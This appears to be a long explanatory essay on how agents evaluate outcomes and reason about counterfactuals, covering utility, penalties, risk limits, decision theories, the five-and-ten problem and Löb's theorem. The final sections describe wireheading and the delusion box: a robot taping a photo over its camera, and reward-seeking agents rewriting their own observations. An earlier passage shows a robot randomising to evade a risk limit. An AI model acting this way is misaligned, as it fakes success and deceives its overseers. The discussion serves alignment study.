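The proof also suggests how to find the scores. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. To score any other outcome, the agent compares getting it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The score is the chance of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the two. If the robot's owner is indifferent between "no delivery, vase whole" and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of a perfect delivery and a 1/3 chance of no delivery and a broken vase, the middle outcome scores 2/3. This matches the robot's original scores of 10, 0 and −20, because 0 lies two thirds of the way from −20 to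 10.

Subramani and colleagues show that a utility over histories can't express some goals, such as "make this at least 50% likely, and don't bother about going higher", because if the outcome raises the score, making it still more likely raises the expected score further. In general, a single number for each plan also can't represent strict priorities, as when the owner wants the lowest possible chance of breakage and cares about deliveries only to break ties. Subramani and colleagues add that any ranking of lotteries that a utility over histories can't produce must violate continuity or independence, at least when there are finitely many histories. Someone who finds both conditions reasonable may therefore see little reason to want goals that such a utility can't express.

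### Penalties and limits

A designer who wants good results without bad side effects often starts with a score for the task and subtracts a *penalty* for bad states:

U(s) = R(s) − λB(s),

where R is the task score, B is 1 in a bad state and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. For the robot, R is 10 for a delivery. The original penalty of 20 selects the long route, but with a penalty of 10, the short route wins by 8.5 to 7.9. The switch comes at 16.7, and above 800 the robot stays where it is.

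A designer who sets the penalty for breaking a vase at 20 has not specified how often the vase may break. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes fixed penalties a bad choice for non-negotiable requirements, because the designer has to try different penalties to see whether each one meets the requirement. In one of their examples, finding a penalty that removed half of a network's weights took seven training runs, while a method that used the limit directly took one. Small changes in the penalty can also have large effects. In a simulated task called Ant-Circle, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that agents trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 violated the constraint heavily, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

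Sometimes no penalty gives the wanted result. Suppose the robot also has a middle route that delivers with probability 0.85 and breaks the vase with probability 0.05. If the owner accepts a breakage risk of up to 5%, this is the best route, but no penalty makes it the highest-scoring one. With a penalty of 10, it scores 8.0 against 8.5 for the short route. With a penalty of 20, it scores 7.5 against 7.8 for the long one. At every other penalty, another route also beats it. Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version of this problem, which is to make cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. But minimising cos x + c·sin x, where c sets the size of the penalty, gives 90 degrees if c is below 1 and 0 degrees if it is above 1.

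A *hard limit* states the level directly:

maximise the expected task score, subject to P(bad) ≤ δ.

One way to solve such a problem is to adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the risk is over the limit and lowering it while the risk is under. Ramirez and colleagues found the 30-degree answer this way, with suitable damping. They acknowledge that penalties are fine for mere preferences, that problems with limits can be hard to solve, and that a system may stay within a limit in training but exceed it on new data. A planning agent has a similar weakness because it checks its own predictions against the limit, and those predictions may be wrong.

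With correct predictions, a limit of 0.5% rules out both routes, so the robot waits and delivers nothing. But the robot could get around the limit by tossing a coin, taking the long route on heads and waiting on tails. Its overall risk is then 0.5%, which is allowed, and it delivers 40% of the time. When the coin lands on heads, it takes the 1% risk that the limit was meant to forbid. This also shows how limits violate independence, because the robot prefers waiting to the long route but prefers the coin toss between them to waiting.

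Randomising can greatly improve an agent's chance of reaching its goal when its risk of disaster is limited. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can act or stay put at each step. With one choice of numbers, each action has a 9% chance of reaching the goal, a 1% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of changing nothing, and the overall chance of disaster must not exceed 9%. If the agent uses the same rule at every step and that rule ever lets it act, it will continue until it reaches the goal or disaster, with a 10% chance of disaster. The only such rule within the limit is never to act. But if the agent decides at random once, at the start, with a 90% chance of acting until something happens and a 10% chance of never acting, it stays within the limit and has an 81% chance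 of reaching the goal. An agent that instead counted its actions and stopped after 21 would also stay within the limit, with an 80% chance of reaching the goal.

### Reach-avoid conditions

A *reach-avoid* condition combines a good set of states G with a bad set B. The score of a plan is

P(the agent reaches G before it enters B),

often with a deadline. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses the highest such probability that any policy can achieve as the value of each state. An agent can then work out where it is safe to start, for example by listing every state with a value above 0.9.

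For the robot, reaching G means finishing the trip with the parcel delivered and the vase whole. It takes the short route because its probability of reaching G is 0.855 that way and 0.792 by the long route, even though the short route is ten times as likely to break the vase. Most failures on the short route involve a broken vase, while nearly all failures on the long route are only late parcels, but the condition counts both as equally bad. An owner who cares much more about the vase can't express this in the condition.

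Researchers therefore add other requirements. Omidi and colleagues maximise the reach-avoid probability under a separate limit on the probability of ever entering B. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead minimises a quantity such as battery use among policies whose reach-avoid probability is at least p. If no policy reaches p, it prioritises raising the probability. With p = 0.75, both of the robot's routes would qualify, and the robot could choose the one that used less battery.

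| Outcome evaluator | Short route | Long route | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal test: parcel delivered | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | Short |
| +10 for delivery, −20 for breakage | 7.5 | 7.8 | 0 | Long |
| +10 for delivery, −10 for breakage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 0 | Short |
| Delivery score with at most 0.5% breakage | Ruled out | Ruled out | 0 | Wait |
| Reach-avoid: delivery without breakage | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0 | Short |

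### LeCun's fixed and trainable costs

The designer also has to decide which parts of the evaluator can change with experience. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's design for an autonomous agent, which splits the evaluator in two. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, much like the value estimates that let a planner judge the end of a short rollout. LeCun (2022) also includes a memory of past states and their costs, which the critic could learn from.

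Suppose the delivery robot has an intrinsic cost of 20 for a broken vase. If it learns that bumping the table breaks the vase 30% of the time, its critic can assign an expected cost of 6 to a predicted bump, even in a rollout that ends before the vase hits the floor. The intrinsic cost stays fixed as the robot gets better at predicting bad outcomes.

Fixing the intrinsic cost prevents training from changing it but doesn't ensure that it is right. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem with this module. Sensors can detect damage fairly easily, but it is much less clear how to hard-wire a cost for cruelty. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which presents LeCun's proposal, assigns the influence of culture,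 norms and other people to the critic. But if the critic only predicts intrinsic cost, a norm can affect the agent only when breaking it leads to some hard-wired discomfort. Meta AI lists how to train the critic as an open question.

### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests thinking of an agent's goal as a *goal-model*, which is the same kind of thing as a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes partly from neuroscience theories that treat goals as a type of prediction.

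Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function has to score every possible state of the world, so the usual examples depend on simple features, such as how much of each product a person consumes. An architect with a goal-model of a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how far some other cathedral falls short, or how to weigh a chance of building one cathedral against a chance of building another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask, because part of what makes architects great is that they refuse to compromise and keep moving towards a single ideal.

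He connects this with Abram Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try any of its options, gets direct feedback on each, and is judged only by its final output. A *control* process gets one path through the world, and every step counts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection* (2024) offers a matching example of selection, a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back until they found the target. Ngo points out that a rocket locked on to its target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

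An agent that simulates its actions does both selection and control. Demski's example is a chess program, which compares many possible moves before making each one but plays each real game only once. Its model limits how good its search can be, but its success depends on what happens in the real game. The planners that search with the cross-entropy method and replan after every step also do both, since they select among rollouts to control an arm.

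Ngo accepts that steering works best close to the goal. In his view, a chief executive can steer a company along a stable course, but a student who dreams of becoming one must first select a plan by its chance of success, and a dancer must choose a dance before practising it. One commenter objects that these choices are already control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. Selection, the commenter argues, would be more like learning six dances and performing them all for a coach who picks the best. On Demski's definitions, this seems right about the student's life, but the student can still compare imagined careers, as the chess program compares imagined moves, and needs a way to compare them even if the choice counts as control.

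Ngo's own answer is that people choose whatever best maintains their identity, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", so the outermost process may be control after all. But identity may not settle a choice between two careers, because both may fit the same identity or each may fit a different one. When a commenter asks where identities come from, the reply is that they come from earlier identities and ultimately from what the brain's chemistry once rewarded. If so, identities still depend on something like a score.

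The expected-utility theorem poses a stronger challenge to the proposal. Suppose the architect must choose between a builder with a 90% chance of finishing a plain cathedral and one with a 30% chance of finishing the ideal one. If the architect's choices in all such cases meet the theorem's conditions, they imply a score for each cathedral, even if the architect never thinks in scores. Refusing to compromise may just mean giving the plain cathedral a very low score. If it means preferring any chance of the ideal cathedral, however small, to the certainty of a plain one, it violates the theorem's continuity condition. An architect who can't compare the two builders violates the ordering condition, but still has to hire one of them or build nothing.

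But the theorem doesn't show that agents store utility functions. Another commenter compares a goal-model to a program's source code and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. On that view, an agent could work out rough preferences from its goal-model when it needs them, so the two ideas may be compatible. This reading seems more promising to me because it keeps the detail of the cathedral and still allows the architect to choose a builder.

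Much of the proposal is still undefined. Ngo calls it inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world model is, so describing a goal-model as the same kind of thing explains little. He suspects that world models consist of many partial models that sometimes disagree, and he would like them to resolve most disagreements locally, but he doesn't say how. He also says that goal-models make it possible to talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, but he doesn't define that distance. The goal images in current planners are perhaps the nearest working equivalent, since they have the same form as the predicted states. However, You and colleagues found that the obvious way to measure distance to a goal image works only for states close to the goal.

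Ngo also doesn't explain how an agent should choose between risky plans that miss the ideal in different ways. The delivery robot's goal-model might be a house with the parcel delivered and the vase whole, and either route may fail to produce it. If the robot maximises its chance of a perfect match, it follows the reach-avoid rule and takes the short route. To treat a broken vase as worse than a late parcel, the robot needs to know how much worse it is, and a utility function is the standard way to represent that.

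## What does “if I did this” mean for an agent inside the world it models?

The delivery robot took the long route because its world model scored that route 7.8 and the short route 7.5. The robot never took the short route, so it never tested the 7.5 score. In 2009, the AI safety researcher Anna Salamon asked what such a score describes. She used the term *could/would/should algorithm* for any program that lists the actions it could take, assigns each one the payoff it would bring, and takes the one with the highest payoff. Planners that use tree search or the cross-entropy method fit this description.

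### The action not taken

People, some other animals and chess programs choose roughly this way, which suggests that the method is useful. Salamon objected to the explanation that the agent has several real options and thinking helps it find the best one, on the grounds that such an agent is a deterministic physical system. With the same program and the same sensor readings, the robot takes the long route every time. A world in which it takes the short route must differ somewhere else too, perhaps by a fault in a circuit. If the robot modelled that world literally, it would predict what a robot with a faulty circuit does next, which wouldn't help it choose a route.

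The payoffs can't be arbitrary either. A program that gave 1,000 points to driving into the wall would still be a could/would/should algorithm, but it would drive into the wall.

Explaining "could" is the easier half of the puzzle. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. A falling person lands in the same place whatever they think, but a hiker turns left or right depending on what they believe and want. On Schwarz's account, an agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if the agent would make it given different beliefs or desires. A deterministic robot could therefore have taken the short route, because it would have done so if it had believed that the vase was plastic.

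It is harder to say what would happen if the robot acted differently. If everything the robot does follows from the past and the laws of nature, a different action would have needed a different past or different laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that this causes problems for standard theories of counterfactuals and for theories of choice that rely on them.

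One reply to Salamon is that the robot doesn't have to imagine anything impossible, because it doesn't yet know what it will choose. While it is still calculating, both routes are consistent with everything it knows. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, makes this precise. He reads "if I do a, the outcome will be x" as a *material conditional*, which means "either I don't do a, or the outcome is x". In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel with two taps, and the right one has a "c" on it. Bob assumes that this stands for "cold". In every world he considers possible, he either turns the left tap and gets hot water or turns the right tap and gets cold. He therefore believes both conditionals and turns the left tap. (The "c" stands for *caldo*, which means hot, so he gets a cold shower. But his mistake was about the plumbing.)

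This works only because Bonanno explicitly assumes that Bob considers it possible that he will turn either tap. A material conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If Bob were certain that he would turn the left tap, he would have to accept both "if I turn the right tap, I'll get hot water" and "if I turn the right tap, I'll get cold water". Several philosophers defend the assumption by arguing that nobody can deliberate about a choice they already know they will make, an idea Bonanno quotes Isaac Levi as expressing with "deliberation crowds out prediction".

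The reply leaves a lot unsolved. Even if both routes are open, the robot has to predict what would happen on each, so it needs a rule for which facts to hold fixed and which to change. Philosophers can also assume that a deliberating agent doesn't yet know what it will choose. But a program that can read its own source code may be able to work out its choice before making it, so engineers have to design the agent to prevent this.

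### Conditioning, intervening and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard method for deciding what to hold fixed. In his models, arrows run from causes to their effects. Suppose that before the robot arrived, a human driver steered a cart through the same house. The floor was wet on half of the days, which the driver could see but the robot can't. The causal graph has three arrows:

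- wet floor → route
- wet floor → breakage
- route → breakage

The driver took the long route on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days. The chance of breaking the vase was as follows:

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4% | 16% |
| Long route | 0.4% | 1.6% |

*Conditioning* on the short route means looking only at the trips on which the driver took it. Nine tenths of those trips were on dry days, so the vase broke on 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 16% = 5.2% of them. The same calculation for the long route gives 1.48%. With the usual points and delivery chances, the short route scores 8.46 and the long route 7.70, so a robot that conditions on these records chooses the short route.

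An *intervention* sets the route directly and cuts the arrow from the wet floor to the route. Pearl writes this as do(short) for the short route. The floor is now wet on half of the trips whichever route the robot takes, so the chance of breakage is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 10% for the short route and 1% for the long one. These are the robot's original figures, by which the long route is better. They are the right ones to use because the robot can't see the floor, so its choice of route doesn't depend on whether the floor is wet.

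Ordinary planning therefore needs interventions. A world model trained on recordings learns conditional probabilities, and these match the effects of interventions only if nothing hidden influenced both the recorded actions and their results. Some designers deliberately change the graph, as Koen Holtman does in safety designs where the agent plans with a false world model.

A *counterfactual*, in Pearl's sense, goes back to something that happened and asks what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase, and the owner asks whether the long route would have saved it:

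1. Use what happened to update the background facts. Breakages are more common on wet floors, so the chance that the floor was wet rises from 50% to 0.5 × 16% / 10% = 80%.
2. Set the route to "long", cutting the arrow from the wet floor.
3. Predict the result with the updated facts. If the two routes share no other bad luck, the chance of breakage is 0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 1.36%.

The vase would almost certainly have survived. The robot needs this calculation to learn whether its choice was to blame for the accident. To plan tomorrow's trip, it only needs to predict the result of an intervention, using what it now believes about tomorrow's floor.

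Some plans do depend on true counterfactuals, because other people's guesses about an agent depend on what it would have done in situations that never arose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who is good at predicting her. Bob then gives the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. When Alice holds a low card, she can see the reason to hide it only by considering what would have happened if she had drawn a high one.

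### Where to cut: Newcomb's problem

An agent that intervenes must also decide where in its model to intervene. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It may take both boxes or only the closed one. Earlier, a reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's circuits and is right 99% of the time. The agent's internals then cause both its action and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the closed box.

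Salamon considered three places to put the choice. In *causal decision theory*, the agent intervenes on its action. This cuts the arrow from its internals to the action, so the action is no longer connected to the prediction. Let q be the chance that the million is in the box. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever q is.

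If the agent intervenes on its internals, it imagines having different circuits, which the predictor would have scanned. With one-boxing circuits, it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. With two-boxing circuits, it expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box.

The agent can also intervene on the output of its algorithm, the abstract calculation that its circuits carry out. If the predictor works by running the same calculation, a different output changes both the action and the prediction. The expected payoff is again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes this approach. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes such an agent as asking which output of its decision function would give the best outcome.

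Intervening on an agent's internals and intervening on its algorithm can lead to different choices when the agent has a copy somewhere else. Suppose two robots run the same program in separate buildings, and each must cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Rewiring one robot wouldn't affect the other, so a robot that intervenes on its own internals defects, as does one that intervenes on its action. A robot that intervenes on the shared algorithm's output changes both choices, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

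*Evidential decision theory* conditions on the action, as if the agent had just learned that it had taken it, without cutting any causal links. (An agent can also condition on success and infer what it probably did to achieve it.) In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the action also gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. The usual objection is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking gives it up because smoking is a sign of the lesion, even though quitting does not prevent cancer. It makes the same mistake as a robot that treats the driver's choice of route as harmless because the driver mostly took that route on dry days.

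| How the agent reads "if I did this" | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a copy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the action (evidential) | One box | Cooperate | Don't smoke |
| Intervenes on the action (causal) | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Intervenes on its internals | One box | Defect | Depends on whether the lesion counts as internals |
| Intervenes on the algorithm's output (functional) | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

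*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing by moving in steps from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. The lesion first affects the desire to smoke, then the rule by which a person makes decisions. Next comes a Newcomb problem with the same prediction for everyone, and then the standard one. Nearly everyone agrees that smoking is right in the first case, so critics of causal decision theory have to say where the answer changes. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. The paper adds that if this objection counts against causal decision theory, it counts equally against functional decision theory in this version of the problem. This seems right if the predictor relies on a lesion or a gene, because it can then be very accurate without running anyone's algorithm, and its prediction would stay the same if the algorithm's output were different. An agent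 using functional decision theory therefore has to know how the predictor works, as well as how accurate it is, to decide what to do.

Functional decision theory also gives odd results. In a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent can see the million before it chooses. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes. As Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a functional agent still leaves the $1,000 behind, because an algorithm that took both would probably have found the million missing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result, while critics think it refutes the theory.

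In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes comparing such theories differently, by asking what would happen if someone made a whole population follow each one. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one in which agents maximise their own estimates of their counterfactual utility.

### Agents that predict themselves

The planners described so far receive each candidate action as an input. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is an *embedded agent*, meaning she is part of the world she reasons about. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials. Her next action is a fact about that world, so she has no separate set of buttons to test.

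*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents designed for Emmy's situation. They predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, and they treat each action as evidence about which world they are in. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that robots like itself cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If it conditions on cooperating, the probability of the first possibility rises to 90%, and the chance that its copy cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it conditions on defecting, that chance is 18%. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2.46 points and defecting 1.72. If the robot instead treated its action as an intervention, the copy's chance of cooperating would stay at 50% either way, so defecting would be worth 3 points and cooperating 1.5.

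Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. They also point out that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. But conditioning on an action fails when the agent is certain it won't take that action. The probability of B given action A is P(A and B) / P(A), which becomes 0/0 when P(A) is zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent must give every action a probability above zero.

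Even then, an agent that models its actions and observations together may learn badly. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that does this. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. In their simplest environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. An adversary has to pick those sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would produce one itself. They also prove that after a technical correction to its probabilities, the agent learns any deterministic environment of the kind they consider.

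### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can fail at a much easier choice. It can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all it cares about. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent is a program A() that can refer to its own source code and that of its world, U(). The world returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of this form:

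"If A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y."

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10. If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe because taking the $5 is obviously worse.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P.

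Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" has a false first half. As a material conditional, it is true.
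5. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the source code of the agent and the world, so the agent's own proof system can carry them out.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Because the agent takes the $5, its conclusion "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in the same empty way as Bob's conditionals about a tap he is sure he won't turn. "If I take the $10, I get $10" is also true, and easy to prove from the world's source code. The agent's mistake is to act on the first statement, which Demski and Garrabrant call a *spurious counterfactual*. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof is valid and the agent's choice keeps its conclusion true.

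Without Löb's theorem, steps 1 to 5 would show only that the belief would justify itself if the agent came to hold it. The theorem turns this circular reasoning into a proof. The same effect can be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If two FairBots could prove that both cooperate, both would. By Löb's theorem, they can prove it, so they cooperate.

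The theorem also causes problems for standard theories of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several common logics become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and proposes weaker logics that avoid this. KD45, which Bonanno uses for Bob, is one of the logics that become inconsistent. This doesn't affect Bob, who reasons only about taps, but the same model wouldn't work for an agent that studies its own code.

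### Proposed repairs

One fix is for the agent to look for short proofs first. In the simple world above, it quickly proves that taking the $10 yields $10, and takes it. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can also be short. If someone replaces the world's program with a complicated one that gives the same results, the proof about the $10 gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives another case in which proof length is a poor guide, with an agent that would take one of its two actions only if its own axioms were inconsistent.

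Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since no real program can be certain that its hardware will work. This avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting predictions may be absurd. Suppose a robot can go left for 5 points or right for 10. It always goes left unless a cosmic ray hits its circuits, in which case it goes right and also does 100 points' worth of damage. If it conditions on going right, it expects −90 points, so it goes left. In Schwarz's human version, someone is rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for doing so on purpose. If they have decided to keep their eyes open but do close them, it will probably be by accident, so closing them looks like a good option.

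An intervention that sets the robot's direction would help, because it cuts the causal arrow from the cosmic ray to that direction. Damage then stays very unlikely, and going right is worth about 10 points. But the five-and-ten agent reasons from its source code, and its output follows from that code much as 4 follows from 2 + 2. Ordinary logic has no causal arrow between code and output for an intervention to cut.

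The agent could also learn what its actions do by occasionally trying each one. In *epsilon-exploration*, it takes a random action with some small probability, and it must not be able to predict when. Demski and Garrabrant suggest the rule that an agent too sure of its action should take a different one. Exploration often works, but it can be dangerous, since a robot that is sure it won't drive down the stairs would sometimes have to do so. It can also mislead the agent about the results of deliberate actions, because it only shows the results of random ones. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an agent that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

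A more direct repair is for the agent to defy any proof about its own action. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10, and vice versa. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a defence against spurious proofs, which an adversary could also give to the agent. The rule blocks the derivation at step 2, because the agent's proof system can no longer prove that finding P leads to taking the $5. The agent might first find a proof about its action and defy it. To rule that out, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But even with spurious proofs blocked, in a more complicated world the agent may find no useful proof about the action it won't take.

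*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that the basic mistake is to infer an action's payoff from the fact that the agent chose it. People seem to avoid this mistake without effort. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still see that taking it would leave them with less money. Nobody has yet explained how to make a formal agent avoid the mistake reliably.

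### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Functional decision theory needs such an explanation too. If an algorithm outputs "one box" on a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to output "both" on that input. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of the theory needs a way to reason about such impossibilities. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*.

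In the standard theory of the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the closest possible worlds where its "if" clause holds. If there are no such worlds, the counterfactual is automatically true. French (2024), in *Reflection*, illustrates the problem this causes with two sentences, "if Sally were to square the circle, we would be surprised" and "if Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised". The standard theory makes both true because squaring the circle is impossible. A functional agent that relied on this theory would find that the output it won't give leads both to a million dollars and to nothing, which is the five-and-ten problem again.

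Timothy Williamson defends the standard theory, arguing that people misjudge these unusual cases because they rely on a rule of thumb that usually works well for conditionals. Berto, French and colleagues reply that common sense is right and some counterpossibles are false. Many philosophers who agree with them add *impossible worlds*, where contradictions can hold, to the possible ones.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that this often treats all impossibilities alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but ordinary logic still seems to apply to "if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal". Their system keeps classical logic for impossibilities of this kind and suspends it only for outright contradictions. This makes sensible reasoning about the impossible easier to formalise, but it wouldn't tell an agent what to expect, because someone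 still has to supply the function that picks out the relevant worlds for each "if" clause.

Kocurek argues that functional decision theory can often avoid the problem because "my algorithm" can refer to different algorithms in different worlds, just as "the fastest robot" can refer to different robots. On this reading, "if my algorithm chose one box" describes a possible world in which the agent has a different algorithm, and the theory gives the same advice in Newcomb's problem. This reading suits people, who don't know exactly how they make decisions, but not a program that knows its own source code and is certain that it would still be running that code whatever the output was.

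For those agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The agent can then suppose a contradiction in its own language while the theorist's probabilities still add up to 1. It still needs to know which changes of meaning are reasonable, which Kocurek says depends on the context. Researchers have methods for discovering causal arrows from data but none for discovering what depends on the output of a mathematical function. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn, through ordinary training, which of these dependencies lead to good choices. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* instead sets counterpossibles aside and uses a practical test of when two algorithms count as equivalent.

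## Does judging predicted states stop an agent from fooling itself?

However an agent interprets "if I did this", its designer has to decide what kind of outcome it predicts and judges. The delivery robot could predict what its camera will show at the end of the trip, or where the parcel will be. These normally match, but suppose the robot can tape a photograph of a delivered parcel over its lens. If it judges predicted camera images, taping the photograph there is its best plan, because doing so is quick and reliable and doesn't take the robot near the vase.

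Researchers call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats neglected their food to keep activating a wire that ran into the pleasure centres of their brains. An agent that judges predicted states of the world has much less reason to wirehead. But its goal then has to refer to things inside a model that it learned and may later revise.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a small program d. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). Initially, d leaves the observation unchanged.

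Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all variants of AIXI, would use the box. They assumed each agent had explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, and presented most of their reasoning as arguments rather than proofs.

A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box.

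1. If it uses the box and the box exists, it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Using the box is therefore worth at least p per step.
2. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ in worlds that contain a box and at most 1 in worlds that don't. That is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p).
3. So it uses the box once p is greater than p·r̄ + (1 − p), which means once p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 needs to be 91% sure, and further exploration can make it that sure.

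A goal-seeking agent scores one point when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with every step the agent takes. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps of real work, but a box that fakes observations has probability p of producing the same evidence of success in three steps. The work is worth 1/1,024 of a point and using the box is worth at least p/8, so the agent uses the box if p is above 1/128.

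A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making mistakes about the real world, but if it programs the delusion box to show an endless row of zeros, it can predict every observation correctly. It also learns about the box sooner than it learns about the world. A predictor makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ. If "there is a delusion box" has a prior of one in a thousand, the agent learns it after about ten mistakes. A full description of the world with the box in it must be less probable, and if its prior is one in a million, learning it would take about twenty mistakes.

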